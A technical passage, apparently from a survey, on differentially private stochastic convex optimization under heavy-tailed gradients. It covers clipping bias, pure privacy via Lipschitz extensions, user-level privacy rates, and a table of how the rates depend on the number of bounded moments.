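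The method computes on the order of $n^2$ gradients, or $\varepsilon^2n^3/(d\log(1/\delta))$ if that is larger. In the example, the second number is larger, at about $5\times10^8$. The 2022 method needs about $n^{2+1/k}$ gradients, which is $10^{10}$ in the example for $k = 2$.

The groups are unnecessary if the learner can compute an upper bound on each $L_z$, as in least squares. It can then replace every record whose bound exceeds $C$ by a dummy record with zero loss and run an existing private algorithm for $C$-Lipschitz losses. Privacy survives because the learner judges each record on its own, so neighbouring samples remain neighbours. This also removes the extra logarithmic factors. Discarding a record loses its whole gradient, not just the part above $C$, so the bias can be as large as $G_k^k/C^{k-1}$. (The paper divides this by $k - 1$, which is correct for clipping but not for discarding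 when $k > 2$. Only the constant changes.)

### Pure privacy

Clipped gradient descent does worse under pure privacy, because the privacy losses of $T$ steps add up in full. The noise in each step then grows like $T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, from April 2026, replaces the loss itself by its Lipschitz extension

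$$\ell_C(w, z) = \min_{v\in W}\big\{\ell(v, z) + C\|w - v\|\big\}.$$

This function is convex and $C$-Lipschitz, never exceeds the original loss, and equals it whenever $L_z \le C$. For least squares on the whole space, it is again the Huber loss. The learner minimises the regularised extension and adds noise once, to the minimiser.

On a set of diameter $R$, the extension can lower the average loss by about $Rb$, where $b$ is the clipping bias. Under strong convexity, the minimisers of the original and extended losses can then be a distance of order $\sqrt{Rb/\lambda}$ apart. This is too large when $R$ is the diameter of $W$, so the method repeats the step on smaller and smaller balls around its noisy answers. If the current diameter is $s$ times the target, the next is about $s^{1/(k+1)}$ times the target. For $k = 2$, a factor of 1,000 falls to 10 and then to about 2, ignoring constants.

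Combined with population localisation, this gives an excess population loss of order

$$M\Big(G_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{n}} + G_k\Big(\frac{d\log(1/\rho)}{\varepsilon n}\Big)^{1-1/k}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1 - \rho$. The lower bound has $d + \log(1/\rho)$ where this has $d\log(1/\rho)$. With 100 features, $\rho = 0.01$ and $k = 2$, the difference is a factor of about 2.

A pure guarantee cannot fail even with a tiny probability, so the solver must certify its accuracy before the learner adds noise. On very steep data, this can take a long time. The running time is polynomial with high probability, and always polynomial if $L$ is finite and not too large. For hinge and absolute-value losses on balls and polytopes, it is always polynomial, even if $L$ is infinite. To avoid computing each extension separately, the solver optimises $w$ together with one extra vector per record.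 For a group of 10,000 records with 100 features, this gives about a million variables.

### When one person contributes many records

A phone user may contribute thousands of messages, and protecting each message separately does not protect the person. User-level privacy calls two samples neighbours if they differ in all the records of one user. Suppose that $n$ users hold $m$ independent records each. For bounded gradients, the optimal rate is then

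$$LM\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m}\Big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The privacy term falls with $m$ because the average of a user's $m$ gradients typically lies within about $L/\sqrt m$ of the population gradient.

An unusual user can still be much further away, so the algorithms need protection against outliers. *On User-Level Private Convex Optimization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that deleting users hardly moves the minimiser of a strongly convex loss on typical data, and then perturbs the output. The required number of users does not depend on $d$. *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2023) removes outlying users before averaging gradients, and reaches the optimal rate in polynomial time even for non-smooth losses.

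*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* later extended this to moment bounds. Its rate is

$$M\Big(\frac{G_2}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{G_2\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt m} + \min\Big\{G_2\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon nm}\Big)^{1/2},\ G_k\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon nm}\Big)^{1-1/k}\Big\}\Big),$$

again up to logarithms, and never more than order $MG_2$. The second term is the price of hiding ordinary variation between users, and the third is the price of rare, very large gradients. A matching lower bound holds if $\delta$ is below a small multiple of both $1/(nm)$ and $\varepsilon^2/d$. Setting $m = 1$ also gives a lower bound for ordinary $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy.

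At each gradient step, the algorithm finds a cluster that contains most users' average gradients. It clips every user's gradient to a ball around the cluster's centre instead of around zero, which allows a much smaller radius. The algorithm does not release the centre, so it adds noise only to the final average.

The algorithm uses the same users at every step, so its current vector depends on their data, and the clipping bias could be larger than for a fixed vector. Privacy provides stability by limiting how much the current vector depends on any one user, which keeps that user's average contribution to the bias close to what it would be for an independent user. The proof bounds the squared bias averaged over all steps, because requiring a small bias at every step would worsen the rate.

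The theorem needs about $1/\varepsilon$ users up to logarithmic factors, but these factors are large. It requires a constant times $\Lambda^6/\varepsilon$ users, where $\Lambda$ is about 42 for 10,000 users with 100 records each and the example's other values. This comes to nearly six billion users times the constant. The method computes about $n^2m^2$ gradients, or $10^{12}$ for these numbers. For bounded gradients, *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) gives methods that compute about $n^{11/8}m^{5/4} = 10^8$ gradients, or $(nm)^{9/8} \approx 6\times10^6$ if the loss is smooth.

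### How the rates depend on k

As $k$ grows, the exponent $1 - 1/k$ approaches 1 and $G_k$ approaches $L$, so all three rates approach their bounded-gradient versions. The table shows the privacy terms for 10,000 people, with $G_2 = G_k = M = 1$, constants set to 1 and all logarithms omitted except $\log(1/\delta)$.

| Moments $k$ | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy | Pure privacy | User-level, 100 records each |
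|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.0070 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 8 | 0.0085 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| Bounded gradients | 0.0043 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

The sampling term is 0.01 in the first two columns and 0.001 in the last. With bounded gradients, the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy term stays below the sampling term up to about 540 features. This limit falls to about 145 features for $k = 8$ and about 25 for $k = 4$. With only two moments ($k = 2$), the privacy term exceeds the sampling term even for a single feature.

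More records per user can make up for heavy tails if $k$ is above 2. When $k = 4$, the term for rare large gradients falls below the term for ordinary variation once each user has about 230 records. When $k = 8$, about six records are enough. When $k = 2$, the term for rare large gradients stays larger no matter how many records each user contributes.
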